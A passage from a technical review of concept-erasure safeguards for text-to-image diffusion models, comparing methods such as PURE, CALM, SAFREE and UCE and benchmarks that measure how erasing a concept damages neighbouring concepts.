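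These two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, because images that barely differ from the originals should match their prompts about as well as the originals do. SpongeBob's score returned to 27.24 when CARE erased both Snoopy and Mickey, so the low scores may be an error. In the celebrity tests, the CLIP scores for other people hardly changed, which makes those tests better evidence for CARE.

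In Upman and colleagues' test on Bruce Lee, nearly all the erasure occurred as γ rose from 0.10 to 0.20, although they describe γ as a way to adjust the balance between erasing and preserving. His CLIP score was 30.01 at γ = 0.10, so CARE had erased almost nothing, and 17.19 at 0.20. Raising γ further to 1 changed the erasure little but increased FID for Tom Cruise from 6.53 to 10.06.

The choice of protected concepts also mattered. When CARE protected concepts related to Bruce Lee instead of its default set, his CLIP score rose from 17.19 to 22.88, indicating weaker erasure. Upman and colleagues explain that such concepts contain part of what identifies the target, so CARE protects that part too. This would explain the weaker erasure, but not why FID for Tom Cruise also worsened, from 6.53 to 9.98. CARE may therefore be least able to protect the neighbouring concepts that most need protection.

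### PURE: taking directions from the emerging picture

AdaVD and CARE derive the target's direction from its name, as UCE does. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that directions derived from text miss prompts that evoke a concept without naming it. Its method, PURE, instead uses the attention layers' outputs as the model draws the target. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version called CASE.

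These outputs, called attention activations, are weighted averages of value vectors, one for each image location. The weights depend on the image features, so an activation reflects the partly generated image as well as the prompt.

For "Pikachu", PURE starts with six short prompts, such as "a photo of Pikachu". It runs 10 denoising steps from each of 10 random latents per prompt and averages the activations over all image locations, which gives 600 vectors in each layer. An SVD then finds the main directions of these vectors, and the matrix P_F projects onto them. PURE builds a second matrix, P_R, in the same way from prompts for concepts to protect. The edit is

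E = I − P_F(I − P_R)

E takes the part of a vector outside the protected subspace, projects it onto the target's subspace and subtracts the result from the original vector. Vectors inside the protected subspace therefore stay the same.

PURE records activations during generation but stores its edit in the weights, multiplying both W_K and W_V by E in every layer. Editing the values makes sense because an activation is an average of values, so the edit has the same effect as editing the activation, at least in a layer with a single attention map. (Stable Diffusion's layers use several in parallel.) The reason for editing the keys is less clear, because a direction found among averages of values may not have the same meaning among keys. PURE's edit is also linear, so it cannot be switched off automatically for permitted prompts, as AdaVD's can.

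Moon and colleagues tested the main idea by training simple classifiers to separate prompts for a target concept from prompts for related concepts. One classifier used text embeddings and the other used activations, each projected onto its own main directions. On new, more varied prompts for the target, the text classifier recognised only 12.0%, compared with 64.3% for the activation classifier, even when both sets of directions came from six vectors. However, Moon and colleagues do not report false alarms, and a classifier that flagged every prompt would score 100%. The original concern was prompts that leave out the concept's name, but the new prompts weren't limited to those.

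In actual edits, the target still appeared in 39.2% of images when the directions came from text embeddings, compared with 13.9% when they came from activations. Recognition of related concepts was almost the same, at 61.3% and 60.6% respectively. When PURE recorded activations from one denoising step instead of ten, the target appeared in 74.1% of images, about as often as with the unedited model.

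Moon and colleagues also compared PURE with AdaVD and other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The adversarial prompts in the table come from Ring-A-Bell.

| Erased concepts | Method | Target detected | Related concepts recognised | Adversarial ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three artists | Unedited | 65.5% | 63.6% | 55.5% |
| | AdaVD | 34.7% | 63.7% | 52.3% |
| | PURE | 20.7% | 60.1% | 17.4% |
| Three characters | Unedited | 85.5% | 66.3% | 42.5% |
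| | AdaVD | 3.7% | 66.7% | 34.1% |
| | PURE | 7.7% | 59.8% | 11.4% |
| Three celebrities | Unedited | 68.5% | 62.1% | 45.0% |
| | AdaVD | 0.0% | 60.6% | 41.6% |
| | PURE | 10.2% | 60.7% | 4.4% |
| Nudity | Unedited | 37.7% | 60.9% | 73.1% |
| | AdaVD | 38.2% | 59.3% | 70.1% |
| | PURE | 1.6% | 40.2% | 2.7% |

AdaVD erased characters and celebrities more completely than PURE on ordinary prompts, but adversarial prompts worked almost as well against it as against the unedited model. Its narrow threshold would lead one to expect this, because an adversarial prompt can evoke a celebrity without any token close in direction to the name.

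AdaVD's failure on nudity conflicts with Wang and colleagues' own test, in which it removed about 85% of the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected on I2P. They report using a more gradual δ for nudity, so the results may differ because the settings did.

Moon and colleagues measured PURE's effect on related artists, characters and celebrities only with concepts that PURE had protected, nine per category. MACE's celebrity test has the same weakness. When PURE erased nudity, it protected no concepts, and recognition of related concepts fell by about a third. In another test without protected concepts, the CLIP score for other artists' styles was 25.1 after PURE erased one style and 19.6 after it erased 100. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that the protected set is essential and that choosing one is difficult when a target overlaps with many similar concepts.

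### HOSE: trouble with "cassette player" and "tench"

*HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) also edits the key and value weights, but it applies the projection to the change in the weights. It finds the directions that the text embeddings of permitted concepts use most and confines the change to the remaining ones. Double Projections follows a similar principle, but HOSE allows changes in directions that permitted concepts use a little. The limit on this use depends on the layer. For unsafe content, it is 5% of the strongest direction's eigenvalue (a measure of how heavily the embeddings use that direction) in the early layers and 20% in most of the deeper ones.

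The looser limit makes erasure stronger but does more damage. HOSE reduced nudity detections on I2P from 560 to 116, while the CLIP score on COCO fell from 26.38 to 26.12. Using the 20% limit in every layer reduced detections to 54, but the CLIP score fell to 25.25.

Wei and colleagues then erased five ImageNet classes one at a time. Detection of the target fell by 97.2% for "parachute", 90.1% for "church" and 83.3% for "English springer", a breed of dog. It fell by only 63.9% for "tench", a freshwater fish, and 55.6% for "cassette player". Erasing "cassette player" also left blurred or distorted textures in some images.

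Wei and colleagues say "cassette player" is hard to remove without affecting other electronic devices because it overlaps with them. That is plausible, but results from Double Projections suggest that the choice of anchor or protected concepts may matter too. Double Projections erased the Imagenette classes, which include "cassette player", almost completely and with little damage to the others. The two tests used different detectors and prompts, however, so they are not directly comparable.

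Erasing "tench" lowered detection of both "church" and "cassette player" by 11.1%, while erasing any of the other four classes never lowered detection of another class by more than 5.6%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the edit also suppressed features that often appear with the fish, such as repetitive textures and watery backgrounds, but it isn't obvious why churches or cassette players would depend on those. The drops may also be partly due to chance. Nearly all the percentages in this test are multiples of 1/36, so there were probably 36 images per class, and a drop of 11.1% would be only four images.

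## Why overlapping concepts are erased together

Projection removes a direction from every vector that has a component along it, including the vectors of permitted concepts. The more closely a permitted concept's vector aligns with the erased direction, the more of that vector projection removes.

### The cost of one direction

Let u be the direction to erase and x the vector of a neighbouring concept, both of length 1, and let ρ be the cosine between them. The component of x along u is ρu, so projection leaves x − ρu. By Pythagoras' theorem, the length of what remains is

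√(1 − ρ²)

If the target is "weapon" and its cosine with "tool" is 0.8, projection leaves "tool" with 0.6 of its length. A concept whose cosine with the target is 0.3 keeps 0.95. The loss grows roughly with the square of the cosine, so projection can badly damage close neighbours while hardly affecting distant concepts.

Projection removes the part of the "tool" vector that it shares with "weapon", which changes the vector's direction as well as its length. Scaling it back to its original length therefore doesn't restore it. When the cosine between the two vectors is 0.8, projection turns "tool" by 53 degrees, whereas at 0.3 it would turn it by 17.

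An orthogonal projection cannot fully erase the target and also leave an overlapping neighbour untouched. PARSE, Saha and colleagues' method, protects the neighbour completely, but the target then keeps a fraction ρ of its length.

Other linear edits can do both, but they have drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues' Double Projections method does both for listed concepts but can move unlisted ones further. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from neural networks' internal vectors, gives a small example where orthogonal projection deletes a feature that could be partly rebuilt from the remaining features. Rebuilding it halves the average squared change to the data, and the target is still impossible to predict from the result. However, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) observes that earlier attempts to keep more useful information lost the guarantee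 that no linear classifier can recover the erased concept.

Even unrelated texts overlap a little in CLIP. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average cosine of about 0.3 between embeddings of the same kind, such as two COCO captions, and an average of zero after subtracting the mean embedding. A cosine of 0.3 may mean only that both vectors come from text. This figure is for CLIP's final whole-caption vector and may differ for individual tokens. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) found a similar shared component in sentence-embedding models, and it hardly changed between languages. Projecting out a keyword's raw vector also removes some of what all prompts share. Semantic Surgery reduces this problem by subtracting the empty prompt's embedding first.

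### Why more keywords widen the damage

One word seldom covers a whole concept, so Yoon and colleagues let users give SAFREE a list of keywords, whose vectors together span the erased subspace. If k erased directions are perpendicular and have cosines ρ₁ to ρₖ with a neighbour, the neighbour's remaining length is

√(1 − ρ₁² − … − ρₖ²)

Removing one direction that has a cosine of 0.3 with a neighbouring concept's embedding leaves that embedding with 0.95 of its length. Removing five such directions, all orthogonal to each other, leaves 0.74, and removing ten leaves only 0.32, although removing any one of the ten alone would do little harm.

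Real keywords are not perpendicular. If their vectors, scaled to length 1, are the columns of C, and r = Cᵀx lists their cosines with the neighbour, the remaining length is

√(1 − rᵀ(CᵀC)⁻¹r)

The inverse corrects for overlap between the keywords, so the formula counts a shared component only once. Adding a keyword can increase the neighbour's loss but never reduce it. The increase depends on how closely the neighbour aligns with the part of the new keyword outside the existing subspace.

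Erasing a near-synonym along with the target concept can do much more damage to a related concept. Let "weapon" be (0.6, 0.8) and "tool" be (0, 1), as before, and add "gun" at (0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with "weapon". Projecting out "weapon" alone leaves "tool" with 0.6 of its length, but projecting out both "weapon" and "gun" reduces it to zero, because the two vectors span the whole plane.

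The effect is smaller in CLIP than in the example, because CLIP's vectors have 768 dimensions instead of two. Erasing 20 directions would remove, on average, only 20/768, or 2.6%, of a randomly chosen vector's squared length. But full projection still removes the small difference between two synonyms as thoroughly as the meaning they share. CE-SDWV limits this by erasing only the strongest directions in its vocabulary.

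Another remedy, used in *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), is to classify the prompt first and then project out only the keywords for the categories detected. A prompt flagged for gore alone loses 11 directions instead of all 34, and one that names a protected cartoon character loses only the two for that character's English and Chinese names.

### Unsafe content does not fit one small subspace

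In *Keep It CALM*, the most direct study of this problem, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) asked whether a single subspace could represent unsafe content in general. They used ChatGPT to write 30 terms for each of seven categories: harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence. They then computed a pooled embedding of each term with Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder and used SVD to find the main directions of each category.

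They measured coverage as the average share of a term's squared length that lies inside the subspace. This is the same quantity as the loss in the formulas above, so it measures coverage for unsafe terms and damage for permitted ones.

The subspaces depended heavily on the word list. Park and colleagues drew two separate lists from the same category and compared the resulting subspaces on a scale where 1 means identical. The score was 0.34 with five terms per list, 0.56 with ten and 0.65 with 20. Two separate lists of 20 cannot come from only 30 terms, so the last pair must have shared terms or come from a larger pool. Harmless categories scored slightly higher, at 0.37, 0.62 and 0.73. The instability therefore comes mostly from estimating a subspace from a few words and is not specific to unsafe content.

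Different unsafe categories overlapped little, averaging 0.028, compared with 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories and 0.076 for groups of dog breeds. Random subspaces of the same size would score about 0.01. However, Park and colleagues first subtracted each category's average vector, which would have removed any direction common to all unsafe terms. The result shows that the categories vary in different ways, but it doesn't rule out a shared "unsafe" direction.

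In a third test, they built a subspace from six categories and measured how well it covered the seventh. It covered the seventh far less well than the other six, and adding more directions did not close the gap. This is the most useful of the three results for anyone running a safeguard, because it suggests that a keyword list for known harms gives limited protection against unlisted kinds of harm.

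### Broader removal reaches permitted concepts

If a small subspace misses too much, a larger one could capture more. To estimate how large it should be, Park and colleagues calculated the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors spreads. The effective rank is 1 if every vector lies along one line and 10 if the set spreads equally over ten perpendicular directions. Single categories had an effective rank of about 22, and all seven together had 187.

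These two figures are inconsistent. Under the paper's definition, the pooled value can be at most the sum of the seven separate values plus six for the differences between the categories' averages, which is about 160. Both figures also depend on the length of the word lists, because 30 terms can spread over at most 29 directions once their average is subtracted. The broader conclusion still holds, since even 160 directions is a large part of a 768-dimensional space. Erasing that many would remove about a fifth of a randomly chosen vector's squared length.

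An edit can suppress the pictures without removing every direction, even when the effective rank is high. In the tests of CE-SDWV, removing nine directions eliminated most nudity detections. The image network may depend on only a few of the directions in which the words differ.

Park and colleagues then listed terms for permitted concepts close to the unsafe ones, drawn from combat sports, historical conflict, action films, emergency medicine, and hunting and butchery. A linear classifier trained to separate unsafe terms from ordinary harmless ones recognised 94.5% of unsafe terms it had not seen in training. It wrongly flagged only 3.4% of ordinary harmless terms, but 27.0% of the listed terms.

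The 94.5% suggests that unsafe terms share a direction that separates them from everyday words. The 27.0% shows that many permitted terms lie on the unsafe side of the boundary, partly because the training data apparently included no permitted terms near it. With such examples, the classifier might have learned a better boundary. But some errors would remain, because some words are on both lists and a classifier that sees only the word cannot label both uses correctly. "Bleeding" is listed as an unsafe term for self-harm and a permitted term in emergency medicine, and "skinning" is listed under both shocking content and butchery.

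Projection damaged terms in the same order. Park and colleagues removed a pooled unsafe subspace, then measured how much each term's vector changed and how many of its ten nearest words it kept. Unsafe terms changed most, followed by permitted terms near the boundary and then ordinary terms. Removing more directions increased the damage to permitted terms and eventually affected ordinary ones. They saw the same broad pattern in T5 and in the larger CLIP-type encoder that SDXL uses.

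With a fixed subspace, coverage trades off against selectivity because a small subspace misses unsafe terms and a large one removes directions needed to represent permitted terms. But all these tests measured embeddings of short terms, so they do not show how much the generated images would change.

### CALM: a small move towards a permitted counterpart

Park and colleagues' own safeguard, CALM, chooses its edit separately for each prompt. It stores 30 pairs of unsafe and permitted terms for each category, such as "warfare" and "strategy game", or "corpse" and "mannequin". For pair i, with unsafe embedding uᵢ and permitted embedding bᵢ, CALM calculates the margin

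mᵢ = cos(p, uᵢ) − cos(p, bᵢ)

where p is the pooled embedding of the prompt. A positive margin means that the prompt is closer to the unsafe term. CALM combines the margins in each category into a score that gives most weight to the largest ones. It then selects up to three categories with positive scores. If there are none, it leaves the prompt alone.

For each selected category, CALM averages the differences between the unsafe and permitted vectors and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction q from the permitted side to the unsafe side. If only one category applies, each token vector h becomes

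h′ = h − max(q·h + 0.05‖h‖, 0) · q

CALM doesn't change a token that is already far enough on the permitted side of a boundary. It moves any other token the shortest distance that puts it on the permitted side by a small margin. When a token violates the boundaries of several categories, CALM finds the nearest point on the permitted side of all of them.

Suppose the only pair is "weapon" at (0.6, 0.8) and "tool" at (0, 1). The direction q is then (0.95, −0.32). CALM moves "weapon" by 0.37, to (0.25, 0.92), and leaves "tool" where it is. "Kitchen knife", at (0.28, 0.96), moves by only 0.01. Projecting out "weapon" instead would move "tool" by 0.80 and "kitchen knife" by 0.94.

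CALM preserves neighbouring concepts much better, but it also changes "weapon" far less, and the word's new vector has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the old one. CALM therefore applies a second correction during the first 30% of denoising steps to deal with what remains of the unsafe concept. It compares the noise predictions for the unsafe and permitted terms, and removes from the prompt's guidance any component that points towards the unsafe term.

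CALM is less local than its description suggests, because it uses the pairs separately to select categories but edits the tokens along a single averaged direction for each category. All violent content therefore shares one flat boundary, which may not follow the true border between violent and permitted scenes. Some pairs also rely on wordplay, such as "shooting" with "photography" and "beating" with "drumming", so the permitted term isn't always the nearest safe version of the unsafe scene.

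### How well CALM works

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CALM lowered the attack success rate for nudity from 96.2% to 18.2% on MMA-Diffusion and from 80.2% to 17.6% on UnlearnDiffAtk. With SAFREE, the rates were 60.3% and 28.4%. The next table gives the rates on Ring-A-Bell for several image models. SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion) is an older safeguard that changes the guidance formula to steer each denoising step away from a list of unwanted keywords.

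| Model | No safeguard | SLD | SAFREE | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.7% | 64.6% | 27.8% | 7.6% |
| SDXL | 69.6% | 70.9% | 30.4% | 24.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 73.4% | 64.6% | 72.2% | 43.0% |
| SANA1.5 | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| OmniGen2 | 62.0% | 55.7% | 32.9% | 19.0% |

SAFREE almost completely failed on FLUX.1. If the test used 79 prompts, which would be consistent with the percentages, SAFREE stopped only one more than having no safeguard. It also lowered the CLIP score from 31.1 to 26.1, compared with 28.6 for CALM. CALM did better on both measures, but more than two-fifths of the prompts still succeeded against it.

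SAFREE's failure on FLUX.1 may not extend to later models in the family. *InGuard* tested it on five recent models, using prompts for sexual content, gore and protected characters. SAFREE made between 21.4% (HunyuanImage-2.1) and 58.2% (FLUX.2-klein) of previously unsafe images safe. On FLUX.2-klein, it also noticeably altered 10.0% of the safe images in the test. InGuard's own embedding edit raised the success rate on that model to 67.6% and lowered the share of altered images to 4.9%. It did better than SAFREE on both measures for all five models, but it also replaced SAFREE's all-or-nothing flagging with gradual flagging, so the narrower keyword lists may explain only part of the gain.

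CALM also reduced other kinds of harm. A vision-language model judged how often images generated from 379 I2P prompts showed each of the seven categories, and the average fell from 37.8% to 15.9%. On a separate dataset with 20 categories, CALM lowered the share of unsafe images from 32.0% to 11.5%, compared with 20.5% for SAFREE. Safe-CLIP did better, at 9.0%, but it was trained on that dataset.

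Most of CALM's effect comes from editing the tokens. In small tests with 30 prompts at a time, the attack success rate was 6.7% for the full method, 10.0% without the correction during denoising and 28.9% without the token edit. Replacing CALM with one pooled projection gave 45.6%. Using only a quarter of the pairs made little difference, but which language model wrote them mattered more. On MMA-Diffusion, the success rate ranged from 12.2% with pairs from Gemini to 21.3% with pairs from Qwen3-8B.

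There is less evidence for selectivity. FID on COCO rose only from 24.5 to 24.7 and the CLIP score fell from 31.2 to 30.9, but COCO contains few prompts near the boundary between safe and unsafe content. For prompts about subjects such as combat sports or emergency medicine, Park and colleagues show example images but no scores. Their numerical evidence for these subjects comes from embeddings. Edits based on pairs preserved permitted terms better than removing an unsafe subspace did, and choosing the category for each prompt improved preservation further.

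The CALM paper describes its method as one layer of protection and acknowledges that optimised prompts, such as those in MMA-Diffusion, remain difficult to stop. Attackers who know the stored pairs or the thresholds would be even harder to stop. The paper's analysis covers only the text encoder, so it may miss overlap that arises inside the image network. Generating an image takes about 7.7 seconds with CALM, compared with 5.5 without a safeguard.

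### When more keywords make a safeguard weaker

Longer keyword lists can also weaken the erasure itself. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested SLD on 500 prompts for sexual content and 500 for violence, changing only the keywords it steered away from. Their supplement repeats the test with SAFREE. The table gives the share of Stable Diffusion 1.5 images that were harmful.

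| Keywords used | SLD, sexual prompts | SLD, violent prompts | SAFREE, sexual prompts | SAFREE, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Matching category | 3.2% | 6.2% | 32.6% | 22.0% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% | 72.6% | 41.0% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% | 41.0% | 31.0% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% | 63.0% | 26.6% |

SLD almost eliminated sexual images when it used the matching keywords, but nearly half the images were still harmful when it used all seven categories. Xiang and colleagues explain that each category has its own direction away from harm, and that some of these directions are opposed, so they partly cancel when combined. Steering away from one harm may even move the image towards another, which could be why the keywords for hate slightly increased sexual content.

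The weakening is better established than the increase. It appeared with three different keyword lists and on Stable Diffusion 3, where the share of harmful images from sexual prompts rose from 7.8% with matching keywords to 18.2% with keywords from all seven categories. But on that model the keywords for hate barely changed the share, which was 50.2% with them and 51.0% without a safeguard. Xiang and colleagues also plotted the directions and found that some opposed each other, though a three-dimensional plot can exaggerate opposition between vectors with thousands of dimensions.

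Cancellation could explain the results for SLD, which derives a single direction from the whole keyword list. It explains SAFREE's results less well, because enlarging a subspace never reduces how much projection removes from a given vector. A more likely cause is SAFREE's rule for flagging tokens, which compares how much of the prompt lies outside the subspace when each token is masked. In the earlier example, the prompt contained "gun" at (3, 1, 0) and "barn" at (0, 1, 2), and SAFREE flagged "gun" because the distance was 2.24 with "gun" masked and 1 with "barn" masked. If a longer list adds a keyword at (0, 0, 1), both distances become 1, so SAFREE flags neither token and leaves "gun" unchanged.

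To address this, Xiang and colleagues propose CASG, which uses one category at a time. With SLD, it selects the category whose guidance is closest in direction to the prompt's, and repeats the selection at every denoising step. With SAFREE, it selects the category whose subspace contains the largest share of the prompt's embedding. That rule may favour categories with more keywords, because adding keywords never reduces how much of the embedding a subspace contains.

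Adding CASG to SLD lowered the share of harmful images from 25.2% to 9.8% on T2VSafetyBench, a set of prompts covering several harms, and hardly changed FID or CLIP score. When GPT-4o classified each prompt beforehand instead, the share was 12.3%. Adding CASG to SAFREE lowered the share much less, from 41.5% to 37.5%. Checking seven categories at every step raised SLD's time per image from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds.

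In Park and colleagues' tests on Ring-A-Bell, CASG helped SLD but apparently made SAFREE much worse. The attack success rate fell from 64.6% to 48.1% when CASG was added to SLD, but rose from 27.8% to 72.2% when it was added to SAFREE. Park and colleagues do not explain the difference. CASG may have chosen the wrong category for these adversarial prompts, causing SAFREE to remove directions that had little to do with nudity. CALM is less vulnerable to such a mistake because it can correct for up to three categories at once.

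## Measured damage to neighbouring concepts

Park and colleagues measured how CALM and fixed projections change the vectors of neighbouring concepts, but not how often a model can still generate those concepts. Most benchmarks barely check this either, a gap that *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) criticises. Five benchmarks do test for side effects in generated images: EraseBench, Side Effect Evaluation (SEE), the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (HUB), EMMA and *Erasure or Erosion?*. All five use Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 or 2.1, so their results may not hold for newer models with joint attention.

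### Erasing "cat" and keeping "tiger"

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced EraseBench, which has over 100 concepts and groups neighbours by their relation to the target. The groups are things that look alike (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles (Van Gogh and Cézanne), members of the same broader category (goldfish and guppy), and familiar pairs (lock and key). A language model proposed many of the concepts, and people removed those that unedited models consistently failed to draw.

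Amara and colleagues erased each target with five methods: ESD, UCE, MACE, AdvUnlearn and Receler, which adds small trained layers after each cross-attention layer. They wrote more than ten prompts per concept, generated ten images from each prompt, and classified the images with CLIP. The table shows how often CLIP's label matched the concept named in the prompt after each method erased "cat".

| Method | "cat" | "kitten" | "lynx" | "tiger" | "panther" |
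|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 84% |
| UCE | 47% | 73% | 69% | 90% | 68% |
| ESD | 14% | 29% | 75% | 94% | 42% |
| AdvUnlearn | 19% | 87% | 74% | 99% | 77% |
| MACE | 7% | 31% | 69% | 86% | 45% |
| Receler | 5% | 2% | 12% | 27% | 15% |

Receler removed almost every cat, but also most wild cats. UCE kept most tigers but left a cat in nearly half the images prompted for one. AdvUnlearn kept the most wild cats, but it also kept most kittens, which it should have removed, so its edit doesn't follow the boundary between house cats and wild cats. No method affected "house" or "hot air balloon", which CLIP recognised in 100% of the images prompted for them.

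The next table gives averages over all targets of each type. The first three columns of figures come from the test of objects that look alike.

| Method | Target | Its synonyms and varieties | Similar objects | Similar artists | Other half of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
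| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

On average, Receler damaged similar objects about as much as ESD, MACE and AdvUnlearn did, so its result for "cat" is worse than its typical result. UCE did much more damage in some cases than it did on average. For example, after it erased "goat", recognition of "sheep" fell from 99% to 37%.

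Erasing "lock" reduced recognition of "key" from 98% to 83% with UCE and to 30% with Receler. Locks and keys don't look alike, so the model probably links them because they appear together in its training data. A list of neighbours based only on appearance would miss such pairs.

Amara and colleagues also tried adding neighbours such as "tiger" and "panther" to the set of concepts to preserve. In their example images, this partly restored the neighbours, but distortions remained and the cat gradually came back.

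Images of neighbouring concepts were rated less distorted when the target's synonyms were erased along with it. A model trained on human ratings gave them an average score of 78.3 for freedom from distortion, compared with 71.9 when only the target was erased. This is surprising because the geometry of projection suggests that erasing a longer list would do more damage. However, the score doesn't measure whether the neighbour is still recognisable.

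### Near neighbours and distant concepts

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) directly compares the effects of erasure on close and distant concepts. It covers 206 erased concepts from five domains: objects, celebrities, art styles, unsafe content and company logos. For each target, it tests randomly drawn concepts and the five most similar ones according to ChatGPT. The table shows how often classifiers recognised objects and styles.

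| Method | Target object | Random objects | Similar objects | Random styles | Similar styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94.3% | 94.4% | 94.5% | 67.5% | 68.7% |
| CA | 83.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 39.5% | 27.7% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 93.4% | 86.0% | 39.7% | 30.2% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 87.8% | 74.6% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 91.6% | 79.4% | 62.4% | 58.1% |

Every method that erased the target objects damaged similar objects more than random ones. CA did no harm to other objects, but only because it erased so little. Forget-Me-Not, tested on Stable Diffusion 2.1, left the target in 94.2% of images, yet still reduced recognition of random objects from 92.9% to 75.0%. EMMA's results also confirm that erased concepts can often still be recovered.

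For unsafe targets, the similar concepts were harmless ones that look like the targets. These were recognisable in 63.1% of the unedited model's images, compared with 48.0% after ESD, 57.0% after MACE and 61.9% after UCE. UCE did the least damage, but it also left much of the unsafe content in place.

In EraseBench, UCE preserved artists similar to the erased one better than MACE did, but in EMMA, MACE preserved similar art styles almost twice as well as UCE. Different preserve sets for UCE could explain the reversal. The benchmarks also used different styles and classifiers.

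In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested 33 targets, which were celebrities, artists, protected characters and brands, and unsafe content. For each target, they took as neighbours the 100 words in WordNet, a large dictionary database, that CLIP scored as closest, and generated ten images of each word. SA (Selective Amnesia) is a retraining method based on research into how networks forget. The FID scores in the table are based on COCO captions.

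| Method | Target appears | Neighbours appear | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 64.9% | 59.2% | 13.2 |
| CA | 30.1% | 52.8% | 14.2 |
| UCE | 25.0% | 53.5% | 13.8 |
| SLD | 22.8% | 50.2% | 16.6 |
| SA | 17.3% | 13.1% | 32.6 |
| MACE | 14.8% | 30.6% | 15.3 |
| ESD | 14.3% | 26.0% | 14.5 |
| Receler | 8.6% | 31.6% | 15.2 |

ESD raised FID by only 1.3 points but removed more than half of the neighbours, a mismatch that Bui also found on Imagenette.

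The trade-off also varies with the kind of target. For protected characters and brands, UCE cut the target from 68.3% to 3.4% and its neighbours only from 57.8% to 50.3%. For unsafe content, it spared the neighbours but barely reduced the target, from 64.7% to 60.3%. ESD and MACE both reduced unsafe content to about 34%, but recognition of its neighbours fell from 60.9% to 12.4% with ESD and 13.3% with MACE.

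Some of the damaged neighbours are hard to predict, and few people would think to protect bananas when erasing Pikachu. After Receler erased Pikachu, the number of images with a recognisable banana fell from eight in ten to one, and the number with a recognisable "yellow bird" fell from ten to one. After MACE erased Pikachu, the model drew bananas in the wrong colour, and Moon and colleagues suggest that the edit removed colour features along with the character. Ten images per word is a very small sample, though, and recognition of "bunny" rose from eight to ten under UCE.

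*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (SEE; Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) found much wider damage. Its 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car", combined 79 everyday objects from COCO with three sizes, three colours and three materials. The study tested six methods, including RECE, which edits the same weights as UCE, and generated four images per prompt. With each of four methods, erasing "cup" reduced the share of images in which CLIP recognised "wine glass" from 91% to between 41% and 47%.

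Across all non-target prompts, recognition fell from 92% to 67% with UCE and to between 53% and 58% with the other methods. Saha and colleagues found the greatest losses on prompts closest to the target, whether they measured closeness by CLIP similarity or by the number of differing attributes.

These averages are hard to reconcile with EMMA's results, where UCE, ESD and MACE left random objects almost intact. Both benchmarks use the same 79 objects. The main difference is that nearly all of SEE's prompts include attributes, but the attributes alone cannot explain the gap, because the unedited model scored 92% on the same prompts. Erasure may damage a model's ability to combine an object with attributes before it damages its ability to draw the object.

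### Attributes that move and categories that survive

Another SEE test supports this idea. Each prompt named the erased object with an attribute, then a second object without one, such as a wooden bench and a bird. After the bench was erased, the bird came out wooden. The second object took on the attribute in 35% of images from the unedited model, 52% with UCE, and between 57% and 61% with the other five methods.

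Attention maps from one example show how this can happen. The edit removed the bench but left its adjective, "wooden", in the prompt. In the unedited model, the part of the image showing the bench attended to "wooden", but after erasure the part showing the bird did instead.

HUB measured how often the other objects in a prompt appear in the image when the prompt also names the target. The rate was 56.4% for the unedited model, 60.1% after CA and 49.7% after Receler. Moon and colleagues suggest that the unedited model does worse than some edited ones because it also has to fit the target into the picture. Many edits therefore keep the rest of the scene, but SEE's results suggest that the remaining objects may have the wrong colour, size or material.

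*Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) applied 16 erasure methods to a single target, nudity, and then ran GenEval and T2I-CompBench++, which test whether a model can follow prompts that combine several objects and properties. Methods that erased nudity strongly often left the model much worse at giving objects the right attributes, positions and counts, while methods that preserved these abilities often failed to erase nudity reliably. ACE and ResAlign-u were exceptions, so the trade-off may not be inevitable.

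Counting is unrelated to nudity, so protecting a list of neighbouring concepts would probably not prevent this kind of damage. A test that uses only single-object prompts would not detect it either.

SEE also tested erasing whole categories. After each method had erased "vehicle", the model still drew vehicles in 92% to 95% of images when the prompt named a particular kind, such as a car or a bus, compared with 96% before erasure. In seven of the 11 categories, the figure stayed above 80% for every method. (The count is eight in the paper's text but seven in its table.) The figures for kitchenware and indoor objects fell noticeably, to between 57% and 66%.

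Whether this counts as failure depends on what the user meant by "vehicle". SEE assumes that erasing a category should erase everything in it. By that standard, the edits can remove too much or too little. Erasing "cup" also removed about half of the model's wine glasses, while erasing "vehicle" left almost all of its cars.

### Comparing methods by where they act

UCE, which edits the key and value weights, preserved neighbours best in EraseBench, SEE and HUB, but it usually left more of the target than other methods did. The choice of weights probably doesn't explain these results, because RECE edits the same weights and performed differently in SEE. It preserved less than UCE (58% against 67%) and erased more, leaving the target in 23% of images instead of 30%.

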